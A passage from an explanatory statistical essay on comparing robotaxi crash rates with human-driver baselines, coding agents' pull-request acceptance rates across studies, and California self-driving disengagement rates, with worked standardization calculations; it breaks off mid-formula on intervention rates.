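| San Francisco County (Waymo) | 5.86 | 73% lower |
| County, weighted by Waymo's map cells (Waymo) | 8.08 | 81% lower |

The last two rows are only indicative, because they combine one study's crashes with another study's benchmark. Several things differ:

- The IIHS rate includes all types of vehicle, while Waymo's benchmarks cover passenger vehicles only.
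- The IIHS rate covers 2022 to 2024, while Waymo's researchers published theirs in 2024 from earlier data.
- IIHS used mileage totals for the whole area, while Waymo's researchers built theirs from traffic estimates for individual roads.
- California's crash records often lack coordinates, so Teoh and colleagues had to match many crashes to the urbanized area by place name.
- The 1.56 counts crashes that the researchers thought a person might report to the police, while the human rates count crashes that the police actually recorded.

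Even so, these differences would have to be very large to explain a county rate 2.4 times the rate for the urbanized area. Much of the gap is probably real, since dense city streets have more crashes per mile than suburbs.

Teoh and colleagues defend the wider area as a reasonable comparison because people drive all over it and estimating county mileage without freeways would need extra assumptions. Those are fair reasons to use a simple method that many researchers could repeat every year. But for comparing Waymo with people driving on the same streets, the 35% is probably much too low. Replacing only the San Francisco baseline would raise the reduction for all four areas from 67% to 74% with the county rate, or 77% with the weighted rate.

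### Counting the same kind of crash

In the raw data, "crash" means different things for Waymo and for human drivers, but all these calculations assume it means the same thing. People fail to report about half of their crashes to the police, including about a third of those with injuries. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report almost any physical contact, and the reports include a car that scraped its underside entering a parking lot and another that was hit by a parking gate arm.

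Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports from all the companies that operate such vehicles. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that were not really crashes, did not happen on a public road or did not involve the automated system, and two that had no usable description, leaving 736. They read each remaining description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. If no two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case.

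Of the 736 crashes, 80 were rated "yes" and 79 "maybe", or 22% in total. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, including 64 of the 159 rated "yes" or "maybe". Assuming all 372 happened in the four areas, the choice of definition has a large effect.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
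| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

No change in the mix of these four cities could have this much effect. Counting the "maybe" cases was cautious, because it made Waymo look worse.

It is less clear that the whole method is cautious, though Teoh and colleagues suggest it is. They checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs for 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest, so the judgments bear some relation to what the police did. But the last group had 577 crashes, so the percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement across all three groups, slightly more than the 159 they counted. This does not prove that 159 is too low, because police may come to a minor crash just because it involves a robotaxi.

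The share of crashes that are reportable depends on where the cars drive. It was 33% in Phoenix, 19% in San Francisco and 13% in Los Angeles. It was 44% on roads with speed limits above 45 mph and 18% on roads with limits of 25 mph or less. Correcting every company's crash count by dividing it by the same number would therefore favor companies that mostly drive on fast roads.

The legal threshold for a police report also differs by state, at $300 of damage in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas. If the researchers assumed a threshold closer to $1,000 when they read the Phoenix descriptions, the 76% reduction there is somewhat too large.

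Like Waymo's change of benchmark in October 2024, a change in the reporting rules can look like a change in safety. In June 2025, NHTSA raised its reporting threshold closer to the one for police reports, so reported crashes per mile would probably have dropped even if the cars had driven exactly as before.

Counting injury crashes takes less interpretation, but the count depends on whether anybody is in the car. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes. Of those 31 crashes, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the Waymo was occupied. If the empty cars' crashes had led to injuries as often as the others, Waymo's injury rate would have been roughly 74% below the human rate instead of 81%. Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question, because putting fewer people at risk is a real benefit unless the empty trips add traffic.

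### Ride-hail drivers as the baseline

People who drive for Uber or Lyft do much the same work as a robotaxi, often on the same streets. *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks*, from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), describes an attempt to measure their crash rate directly. UMTRI did the study for Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned. National statistics were unsuitable because they include only crashes known to the police and do not show how far people drive in each kind of place.

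The study covered 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, excluding some faster roads. Most of the miles came from 1,149 cars with fairly simple equipment. A group of 89 cars had more precise instruments but covered only about half a million miles. Some cars belonged to both groups, so the researchers could see which crashes each method had missed. They used a statistical model to combine the two methods.

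Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports 64.9 crashes per million miles for human ridehail drivers. This is 27 times the IIHS rate for the San Francisco area, mainly because the instruments also recorded minor contacts that nobody would report. Counting only crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, roughly those with an impact speed of 5 mph or more, leaves 66 crashes and a rate of 11.76 per million miles, still almost five times the IIHS rate.

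Cruise compared its first million driverless miles with human ride-hail driving and announced 65% fewer collisions, 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury, and 94% fewer in which its car was the main cause. The last figure relies on the assumption that human drivers were the main cause of half their crashes, which is reasonable for two-vehicle collisions but which the study had not measured for the whole fleet.

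Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, give two reasons why 64.9 may be too high. The model may have counted some crashes twice when the two sets of records did not match exactly. The researchers also had a rate they were confident about for a small part of San Francisco, but used a higher rate for the whole city.

Chen and Shladover built their own ride-hail baseline from the trips and crashes that Uber reported to California's regulator for 2020. Waymo's driverless cars had a lower crash rate than those Uber drivers, and Cruise's had a higher one. Cruise's cars therefore looked much safer than one group of San Francisco ride-hail drivers but less safe than another.

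The two comparisons cover different periods, and Chen and Shladover warn that they had too little data to draw conclusions. But how the human crashes were recorded is probably an important part of the explanation. Instruments in the car can detect a light bump in traffic, while Uber can report only the crashes it hears about. Comparing a robotaxi's complete record with Uber's reports tends to make the robotaxi look worse.

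### Insurance claims as the baseline

Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurance company Swiss Re, counted liability claims instead of police reports. In a liability claim, somebody asks the driver's insurer to pay for damage or injury. They compared Waymo's claims with those against privately owned cars insured in the same postal codes, and weighted the human rates to match where Waymo operated. This is also indirect standardization, but with postal codes instead of map cells.

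Their first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Chen and Shladover report that Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 property-damage claims for human drivers. That is about three property claims, when the human rate would predict about twelve. Chen and Shladover point out that the human mileage was an estimate of how far insured people drive in a year, and that the study combined San Francisco with Phoenix. A postal code also describes where a driver takes out insurance, not where every crash happens, so the human baseline matches Waymo's driving locations less closely than it appears to.

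A later study covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes the results:

| Human baseline | Property-damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All insured drivers | 88% lower | 92% lower |
| Drivers of the latest generation of cars | 86% lower | 90% lower |

Waymo's cars are newer than the average human-driven car, which could give them an advantage in the comparison. The second row shows that the newest human-driven cars do have fewer claims than average, but the difference is far too small to explain Waymo's result.

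These reductions are larger than the 68% that IIHS found, partly because liability claims leave out many crashes that another driver caused. When a car is hit from behind, for example, its own insurer usually doesn't have to pay. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main cause in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Under Cruise's assumption that human drivers are the main cause of half their crashes, Waymo's rate of causing crashes would be about 90% below the human rate. This is close to the result from insurance claims, which used a different method and different data.

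The agreement is encouraging, but Teoh and colleagues judged what caused the crashes from descriptions the companies wrote, and the companies withheld parts of nearly all of them. Counting all crashes, whoever caused them, is less favorable to Waymo but depends less on its account of what happened. That count also includes crashes in which a robotaxi brakes unexpectedly and another car runs into it.

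### The average driver or an attentive one?

So far the human baseline has included people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Scanlon and colleagues' paper on scientific consensus separates comparisons with this "status quo" from questions about how well an automated system ought to drive. It mentions that Goodall, who also did the Autopilot study, attempted to estimate the crash rate of a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious.

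Goodall used studies that record people's everyday driving to estimate how much each kind of bad driving raises the risk of a crash, and adjusted the overall crash rate accordingly. In a simple version, a share *p* of all miles involves impaired or distracted driving, which makes a crash *k* times as likely. Then

model driver's crash rate = average crash rate / (1 − p + p × k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of miles involve such driving and that it makes a crash six times as likely. The average crash rate is then 1.5 times the model driver's rate. In the IIHS data, the human baseline would fall from 4.06 to 2.71 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 53% below that baseline instead of 68%.

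In San Francisco, the regional baseline would fall from 2.40 to 1.60, almost the same as Waymo's rate of 1.56. The same correction would lower the baseline weighted by Waymo's map cells from 8.08 to 5.39, and Waymo's rate would be 71% below that. Whether Waymo does better than an attentive driver in San Francisco may therefore depend mostly on which streets we assume that driver uses.

*Better Than Whom?* (2026), from Changing Lanes, a newsletter that supports automated driving, discusses a harder case. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo argued that the crash showed the benefit of its system, which had slowed the car before the impact. The company also compares its system with a hypothetical human driver who is always alert and watching the road.

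The safety researcher Koopman proposes the stricter standard of a "careful and competent" driver. Such a driver would slow down near a school at drop-off time, before any child appeared, because double-parked cars and a crossing guard are obvious warnings. A car that brakes quickly still fails this standard if it was going too fast for the situation.

Changing Lanes is sympathetic to this standard but takes several objections seriously. After any crash, it is easy to say the car should have been more careful, so regulators would need to define reasonable caution in advance. Companies that fear blame for every incident might also keep their cars away from complicated streets, which would lower their crude crash rates but make the service less useful. And if regulators delay a system that is already better than the average driver, human drivers, including some who are drunk or exhausted, will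 cover those miles instead.

The last objection is strong, but it could justify almost any system that beats the average, even one that drives badly around children. Miles near schools at drop-off time are such a small share of the total that a poor record there would barely affect the overall crash rate. Changing Lanes therefore proposes clear requirements for a few situations that regulators can identify in advance, such as school zones and construction sites, which is a sensible use of strata.

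The average driver is still the right baseline for deciding whether robotaxis are reducing crashes now, but an attentive driver is a better baseline for deciding whether the technology is as safe as it should be. Teoh and colleagues regard both as legitimate questions, but the average rate is much easier to measure because nobody records how many miles careful and competent people drive.

### What the RAVE checklist asks for

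*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) covers many of these problems. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, and the checklist has fifteen recommendations for studies that compare the past crashes of automated vehicles with a benchmark. The recommendations cover the quality of the comparison, openness about data and methods, and the interpretation of the results.

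The checklist requires researchers to address differences in crash reporting and to use matching units. It also calls for them to choose methods that reduce bias and, where doubt remains, to err on the side of making the automated system look less safe. To show how much reporting can matter, it cites Waymo's study of 7.14 million miles, in which 48% of the reported crashes changed the vehicle's speed by less than an estimated 1 mph.

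The checklist lists adjusting for differences in exposure, such as road type or time of day, only as "recommended", which it defines as something researchers could do if the data allow. This seems too weak. The San Francisco figures suggest that poorly matched locations can hide more than half of a system's advantage. If a company chose easy streets, the same mistake could show an advantage that does not exist. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise warns that dividing crashes by miles is not enough.

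The IIHS study, by Teoh and Kidd, follows much of the checklist they helped to write. It matches road type and urban area but not time of day, which probably makes Waymo look worse than it should, as on Waymo's own safety page. Of Waymo's crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, but we cannot calculate separate rates for day and night without mileage by hour.

The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, the form Tesla used in its Autopilot reports. Suppose one system goes 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer. Crashes per mile are also easier to standardize, because we can average them weighted by share of mileage,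 which gives the wrong answer for miles per crash.

Staff from Waymo, Cruise and Swiss Re also helped write the checklist, so it is not an entirely independent standard. Teoh and colleagues judged that a person might have reported 41 of the crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars to the police, compared with 64 for Waymo, but they could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they had no comparable mileage for it. They want regulators to require every company to report its miles by month and location, and to say whether a person was supervising the car. They also warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. Their study ends at 50 million miles, less than a fifth of the distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026.

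## Coding agents compared by the kind of change they propose

Coding agents usually deliver their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that someone then merges or closes. Researchers often compare agents by their acceptance rate, which is the share of requests merged. The remaining share is a failure rate.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,156 pull requests by five agents from December 2024 to July 2025. The pull requests and their types, which a language model assigned, come from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub. Stronger agents have since replaced all five, so the figures are useful for showing the method but not for choosing an agent today.

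| Agent | Requests | Features | Fixes | Documentation | Accepted (crude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2,002 | 28.9% | 28.3% | 11.3% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 569 | 33.2% | 25.1% | 16.9% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 52.5% | 22.3% | 9.4% | 71.9% |
| Copilot | 2,194 | 29.2% | 41.6% | 8.6% | 68.0% |
| Devin | 2,252 | 41.5% | 25.7% | 11.4% | 61.6% |

Across all agents, the acceptance rate was 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for features, 66.0% for fixes and 55.4% for performance work. The unadjusted ranking might therefore be unfair to Claude Code, which mostly wrote features, and to Copilot, which did the most fixes.

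The rates by type in the paper's table are averages over requests, so we can use them directly for standardization. The standard deviations show this, although the table counts "weekly" observations, which could mean that the rates are averages over weeks, with each week weighted equally however many requests it had. For requests that undo an earlier change, the rate is 60.0% and the standard deviation is 54.8%, exactly what three acceptances in five requests would give. The other types fit the same pattern.

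### Codex and Devin

Codex's crude acceptance rate was 16.3 percentage points higher than Devin's. Its lead was 37.4 points on fixes (83.0% against 45.6%), but Devin was ahead on tests (64.7% against 59.6%). A reversal on one type of task is not Simpson's paradox, which would require Devin to be ahead on every type.

Even that disagreement may be due to chance. Pinna and colleagues compared pairs of agents within a task type 64 times, and lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00078 to account for the number of comparisons. Six comparisons met the stricter threshold, five on fixes and one on features. The other 58 do not show that the agents were equally good, because many involved very few requests. For example, Claude Code's 92.3% acceptance rate for documentation, the highest of any agent, comes from 12 of 13 requests being accepted.

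The paper does not print every rate in a form that we can read off exactly, but it gives enough to standardize Codex and Devin using two strata, fixes and everything else. Subtracting the fixes from each agent's total leaves acceptance rates of 75.9% for Codex and 67.1% for Devin on everything else. Fixes make up 31.2% of all requests, so at the pooled mix we get

Codex: 0.312 × 83.0% + 0.688 × 75.9% = 78.1%

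Devin: 0.312 × 45.6% + 0.688 × 67.1% = 60.4%

The gap grows from 16.3 to 17.7 points. About two thirds of it comes from fixes, so a team that wanted an agent for other work should have expected a much smaller difference.

### Adjusting all five agents

We can use the indirect method for all five agents, with the five together as the reference group. In the next table, we apply the pooled acceptance rates for features, fixes, documentation and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) to each agent's mix of changes. The remaining types form a fifth stratum, with an acceptance rate of about 73%.

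| Agent | Accepted | Expected from its mix | Accepted / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.9% | 69.9% | 1.11 |
| Cursor | 74.5% | 70.4% | 1.06 |
| Claude Code | 71.9% | 68.5% | 1.05 |
| Copilot | 68.0% | 68.7% | 0.99 |
| Devin | 61.6% | 69.2% | 0.89 |

The ranking stays the same after adjusting for task mix. The agents' expected rates differ by less than 2 points, while their actual rates differ by more than 16, so task mix explains very little of the gap. Features and fixes make up well over half of every agent's work, and their pooled acceptance rates are almost identical, so Copilot's larger share of fixes barely lowers its expected rate.

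The pooled rates also depend on which agents did each type of task. Excluding Devin's pull requests would raise the acceptance rate for fixes from 66% to 73%, so fixes look as hard as features partly because Devin's fixes were accepted less often than other agents' fixes.

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used the same dataset but kept nearly all of its requests from popular projects (33,549). It gives counts and acceptance rates for each agent and task type, so here we can use direct standardization for all five agents. The published rates are rounded to whole percentages, so the last digit of each standardized rate below is approximate.

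| Agent | Requests | Crude | At the pooled mix | Every type weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,787 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 83% |
| Cursor | 1,532 | 65.1% | 64.7% | 67% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.1% | 59.5% | 66% |
| Devin | 4,818 | 53.7% | 53.4% | 55% |
| Copilot | 4,953 | 43.0% | 42.8% | 45% |

Standardizing to the pooled mix changes no agent's acceptance rate by more than half a percentage point. Codex supplied 65% of the requests, so the pooled mix is close to its own, and standardizing could hardly have changed its rate. But Codex would rank first under any realistic mix, because it had the highest acceptance rate on every type except two small ones, where its rivals' leads are based on 16 requests by Cursor and 8 by Claude Code.

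The last column is the average that Rahman and colleagues report for each agent. It is also a standardized rate, but with an odd standard mix, in which performance work counts as much as features even though features are over 40 times as common. Claude Code gains 7 points from this, partly thanks to 7 acceptances in 8 requests that changed how a project is built. (It made no requests in one rare type, which both of its adjusted figures leave out.)

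### Which requests count

The agents' results differ far more between the two studies than they change under either adjustment. Copilot's acceptance rate was 68.0% in one study and 43.0% in the other, and Copilot and Devin swapped places at the bottom of the ranking.

The difference comes from which requests each study counted. Pinna and colleagues included only closed requests from projects with permissive licenses, and only if someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on them. Rahman and colleagues set none of these conditions and counted requests still open as not accepted.

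| Agent | Share of requests that Pinna and colleagues kept | Accepted, their sample | Accepted, nearly all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 9% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
| Cursor | 37% | 74.5% | 65.1% |
| Claude Code | 30% | 71.9% | 59.1% |
| Copilot | 44% | 68.0% | 43.0% |
| Devin | 47% | 61.6% | 53.7% |

Their rules kept almost half of Devin's requests and less than a tenth of Codex's. Rahman and colleagues found that 98.2% of Codex's requests drew no review comments. If people merge obviously good changes without comment, the few Codex requests that drew comments are probably more doubtful than average. Devin's lead on tests also disappears in the larger data, where Codex had 84% of its 2,029 test requests accepted and Devin had 50% of its 117 accepted.

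Pinna and colleagues had good reason to select pull requests with comments, since they wanted to make sure that somebody had evaluated the change. But whether a pull request attracts comments depends partly on the agent and on how good the change is, so selecting on comments has the same fault as stratifying by the number of steps an agent takes.

Dropping the condition creates a different problem, because many acceptances then involve hardly any scrutiny. In the same dataset, Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that people or their automated tools merged 57.7% of the successful requests within six minutes. Neither study had the ideal sample, in which outside reviewers looked at every request or a random selection of them.

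### Devin's rising acceptance rate

Pinna and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each agent's weekly acceptance rate. Devin's rose by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, or about 24 points from the first week to the last, while the other agents' rates were roughly stable. The line explains only about a third of the variation between Devin's weeks, so the rise was uneven.

Over the same period, the share of features in Devin's work grew by 9.8 percentage points. Pinna and colleagues consider features harder, so they suggest that the trend may understate Devin's improvement. The pooled acceptance rates are 66.1% for features and 71.0% for everything else, so the shift would have lowered acceptance by 0.098 × (71.0% − 66.1%), or about half a point.

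But features do not seem to have been harder for Devin. Rahman and colleagues report that people accepted 54% of its features, 53% of its other requests and 43% of its fixes. If features replaced an average selection of its other work, the change in mix had almost no effect on its acceptance rate, and if they replaced fixes, the change raised it by about a point. Either way, task type explains almost none of the 24-point rise in Devin's acceptance rate. Better models, more experienced users or a move to projects that accept more requests could explain it.

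The trend also affects the comparison between agents, because Devin's record includes months before Codex and Copilot appear in the data. When Pinna and colleagues used only the 11 weeks common to all five agents, Devin's acceptance rate was 68.0%, the same as Copilot's. Matching the dates raised Devin's rate by 6.4 points, much more than adjusting for task type did.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same type

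Even after standardizing by type of change, the agents' tasks may differ in difficulty, because a new button and a new payment system both count as a "feature."

Proposed changes differ in size, and *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that unmerged pull requests tended to involve larger and more invasive changes. Some failures also have little to do with the agent's skill. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) found that the two most common reasons for not merging a fix were failed tests and another pull request having already solved the problem.

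In *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) trained a model on 71,677 pull requests from six agents to predict which ones people would merge. To estimate how much each factor mattered, they shuffled one variable at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the score fell by 0.005 when they shuffled task type, 0.049 when they shuffled the size of the change, and 0.071 when they shuffled the number of earlier requests in the same project. They had to guess the task type from each request's title and put 30% of requests under "other", so task type might have mattered more with better labels, but probably not ten times more.

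The mix of agents has a much larger effect on another comparison in the same data. People merged 55.6% of pull requests that included a line crediting a co-author and 77.5% of those that didn't, a gap of −21.8 points. Most of this gap comes from Codex, which supplied half of the requests, had a high acceptance rate and almost never added the line. Weighting the gap within each agent by that agent's share of all requests gives a gap of about +14 points.

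Adjusting for the agent reversed the crude result. This is close to Simpson's paradox but not quite a case of it, because requests with the line were accepted less often for two of the six agents. The adjusted gap of +14 points is not the right answer either. Most of it comes from Copilot, where the gap was +41.9 points, and Copilot's requests without the line were mostly drafts containing a single saved change. When Yu and colleagues compared only Copilot requests with several saved changes, within the same project, the gap was −1.1 points and compatible with zero, which removed most of the adjusted gap.

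Those drafts may also help explain Copilot's low acceptance rate. If Copilot opens a pull request early and the user gives up on it, the record includes that failure, but it omits bad attempts that users of other agents discard before opening a request. The rates would then have different kinds of attempts in their denominators, which no adjustment for task type can correct.

### Strict and lenient projects

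Repositories also differ in how readily they accept changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which looked only at fixes for slow code, found that a repository's record of merging agents' requests explained acceptance better than anything about the change itself. With size and other factors held equal, the odds of acceptance were about 14 times as high in a repository that had merged all its earlier agent requests as in one that had merged none.

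Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, adjusted for this with a statistical model that gives each repository its own baseline. They studied 9,428 agent requests in 489 popular Python repositories.

| Agent | Requests | Repositories | Accepted (crude) | Estimate for an average repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6,057 | 274 | 90% | 73.5% |
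| Claude Code | 219 | 50 | 76% | 84.3% |
| Copilot | 1,259 | 123 | 69% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 541 | 52 | 54% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 50 | 38% | 43.0% |

In the model, Claude Code moves ahead of Codex, and Cursor moves ahead of Copilot. Neither new lead is statistically significant, so the results are not enough to conclude that Claude Code was better. But they do show that much of Codex's large crude lead over Claude Code may be due to where people used Codex, a possibility that the adjustments for task type did not reveal.

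Separating an agent's effect from that of its repositories requires repositories that used more than one agent. The repository counts in the table add up to 549, but only 489 repositories are distinct, so at most 60 used several agents. For the rest, the model assumes that a repository's strictness is unrelated to which agent its developers chose, which is hard to check. If developers of strict projects preferred Claude Code, the model would still underrate it.

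Russo found the same problem in a broader sample, where 285 of 392 repositories had requests from only one agent. After allowing for the agent, the change and the visible features of the repository, about a quarter of the remaining variation in rejection was between repositories. He recommends comparing agents within the 107 repositories that used several. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) similarly compares requests from agents and people within the same repository, controlling for size. Comparing within repositories is the safest approach, although repositories that try several agents may not be typical.

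### Who chose the agent

Even in the same repository, somebody decides which agent gets which task. A developer might give the hardest problems to the agent they trust most, which would lower that agent's acceptance rate. Experienced developers might also all prefer the same agent, which would raise its rate.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) shows how much this can matter for two more recent models that work inside Claude Code. Fable 5 scored 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard set of programming problems. But on seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026, people merged 89.2% of the requests that named Fable 5 and 91.7% of those that named Opus 4.8.

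| Comparison | Opus 4.8's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 2.6 | 0.5 to 4.6 |
| Within the same developer | 2.1 | −0.6 to 4.9 |
| Within the same developer and repository | 0.9 | −1.7 to 3.5 |

Most of the weaker model's apparent lead disappears once the comparison holds the developer and repository fixed. Hua points out that earlier comparisons of agents, including the one by Pinna and colleagues, did not control for users.

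Differences between developers also make ordinary significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. In Hua's data, the outcomes of two requests by the same developer had a correlation of 0.42. If each developer makes ten requests, the usual correction reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.42, or about 4.8. If outcomes in the study by Pinna and colleagues were as strongly correlated, at least the two weakest of its six significant results would no longer pass the threshold, but Codex's lead over Devin on fixes would still pass easily.

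Controlling for the developer does not control for which tasks the developer gives each model. To address this, Hua used a 19-day period in June 2026 when a US export control directive made Fable 5 unavailable. She followed 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension, with 8,908 developers who used only Opus 4.8 as a comparison group. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The suspension removed the choice between the two models, though users could still have postponed hard tasks or given them to another company's agent.

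The result does not show that the two models were equally capable. Developers were already getting over 90% of their requests merged, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, so acceptance in this data mostly reflects whether that developer was satisfied enough to keep the change. If developers gave both models only tasks that the weaker one could already do, as Hua suspects, the stronger model had few hard tasks on which to show an advantage.

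## Intervention rates over time: test-car disengagements and Claude Code sessions

People decide whether to merge a pull request after an agent has finished. With many systems, a person also watches the work as it happens and steps in when something goes wrong. A falling rate of interventions may mean the system is improving, but the rate also falls when the tasks get easier or people watch less closely. It can also rise while the system improves if people start giving it harder work.

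Regulators and journalists ran into this problem with California's self-driving test cars, and it has come back with coding agents.

### Test cars on different streets

In 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began requiring companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report their miles and "disengagements" every year. A disengagement happens when the system gives up control, or when the test driver takes over because of a technical failure or a safety concern.

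For 2017, Claims Journal (2018) reported that Waymo had 63 disengagements in about 352,000 miles, or 0.18 per 1,000 miles. General Motors (GM), whose test cars used Cruise's system, had 0.8 per 1,000 miles, and the start-up Zoox had about 6. Mercedes-Benz had 824 in about 1,088 miles, or roughly three for every four miles. By these figures, GM's cars seemed to need human help more than four times as often as Waymo's.

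But the two companies drove on different streets. Waymo did much of its California testing near its offices in Mountain View, according to Government Technology's *SF Traffic May Actually Benefit Self-Driving Car Testing*, while Cruise tested in San Francisco. Cruise also had cars in the suburbs of Phoenix, so it could compare how often its cars met particular situations in the two places. The counts below are from General Motors' *Self-Driving Safety Report* (2018).

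The last column is a new calculation. It gives the disengagement rate we would expect in San Francisco from a car as good as Waymo's. It assumes that this one situation caused all disengagements and that Waymo's test streets resembled the Phoenix suburbs.

| Situations per 1,000 miles | San Francisco | Phoenix suburbs | Ratio | Expected disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 1,462 | 919 | 1.6 | 0.29 |
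| Lane change | 772 | 143 | 5.4 | 0.97 |
| Construction blocking the lane | 184 | 10 | 19.1 | 3.4 |
| Passing in the opposing lane | 422 | 17 | 24.3 | 4.4 |
| Driving through construction | 152 | 4 | 39.4 | 7.1 |
| Emergency vehicle | 270 | 6 | 46.6 | 8.4 |

GM's actual rate was 0.8. GM's cars did much worse than Waymo's would have done in San Francisco if left turns caused all the disengagements, but slightly better if lane changes did. The real causes were certainly mixed, and rare situations can change the comparison a lot. If emergency vehicles had caused only 6% of Waymo's disengagements and left turns the rest, Waymo's expected rate in San Francisco would have been 0.8, the same as GM's.

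We cannot tell from the published rates, 0.18 and 0.8, which company was ahead, because the possible effect of the streets is much larger than the gap between the two rates. GM also chose which situations to publish and had an obvious interest in making San Francisco look hard, so its data don't show that Cruise's system was better.

### Disengagements by road type, but not miles

The reports contained nearly all the data needed to adjust for road type. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50*, the old reporting rule, required companies to state whether each disengagement happened on a freeway, a street or another kind of road. The reports also listed each car's monthly miles, as *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) describes. However, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that they did not divide those miles by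 road type.

The reports therefore gave the events in each stratum but not the exposure, which both methods of standardization need.

An early analysis, *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016), includes drivers' reaction times for 652 system failures in Google's and Mercedes-Benz's cars. Of these failures, 639 happened on streets and 13 on highways. We can't tell from these counts alone whether streets were much harder for the cars or the companies did nearly all their testing there.

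The causes of disengagements were not much help either. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), the DMV had no standard categories for them, so each group of researchers made up its own. Before 2018, some companies also didn't say clearly whether the driver or the system had ended the automated driving.

Comparing a company with its own past avoids some differences in reporting, but it doesn't account for changes in where the company drives. GM's disengagement rate fell from about 18 per 1,000 miles in 2016 to 0.8 in 2017. *Safety Case Templates* reports that the lowest rate of any company fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. Much of the decline was probably real improvement, but nobody outside the companies could work out how much.

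Companies could also influence the mix deliberately. Kyle Vogt of Cruise complained that companies chose easy routes and avoided areas with many cyclists and pedestrians to keep their disengagements down, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*.

A successful company's disengagement rate might instead rise. Companies did not have to report disengagements on miles driven under a deployment permit, which covers commercial operation, so when a company gets permission to run a commercial service in an area, its routine driving there can disappear from the test record. If the remaining test miles are in newer or harder places, the rate may rise even though the cars are better everywhere.

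Test mileage also varied greatly from year to year. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the 2023 reporting year but only 4.5 million in 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The total rose above 9 million again in 2025. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The campaign group Consumer Watchdog nevertheless used the 2025 figures to criticize a robotaxi service planned by Uber, Lucid and Nuro.

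### The watcher's effect

Even with miles for every type of road, there would be another problem, because an intervention depends on the person watching as well as on the system. Suppose that

- *p* is the share of tasks in which the system makes a mistake that needs correcting,
- *s* is the share of those tasks in which the watcher steps in, and
- *f* is the share of all other tasks in which the watcher steps in unnecessarily.

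Then

intervention rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

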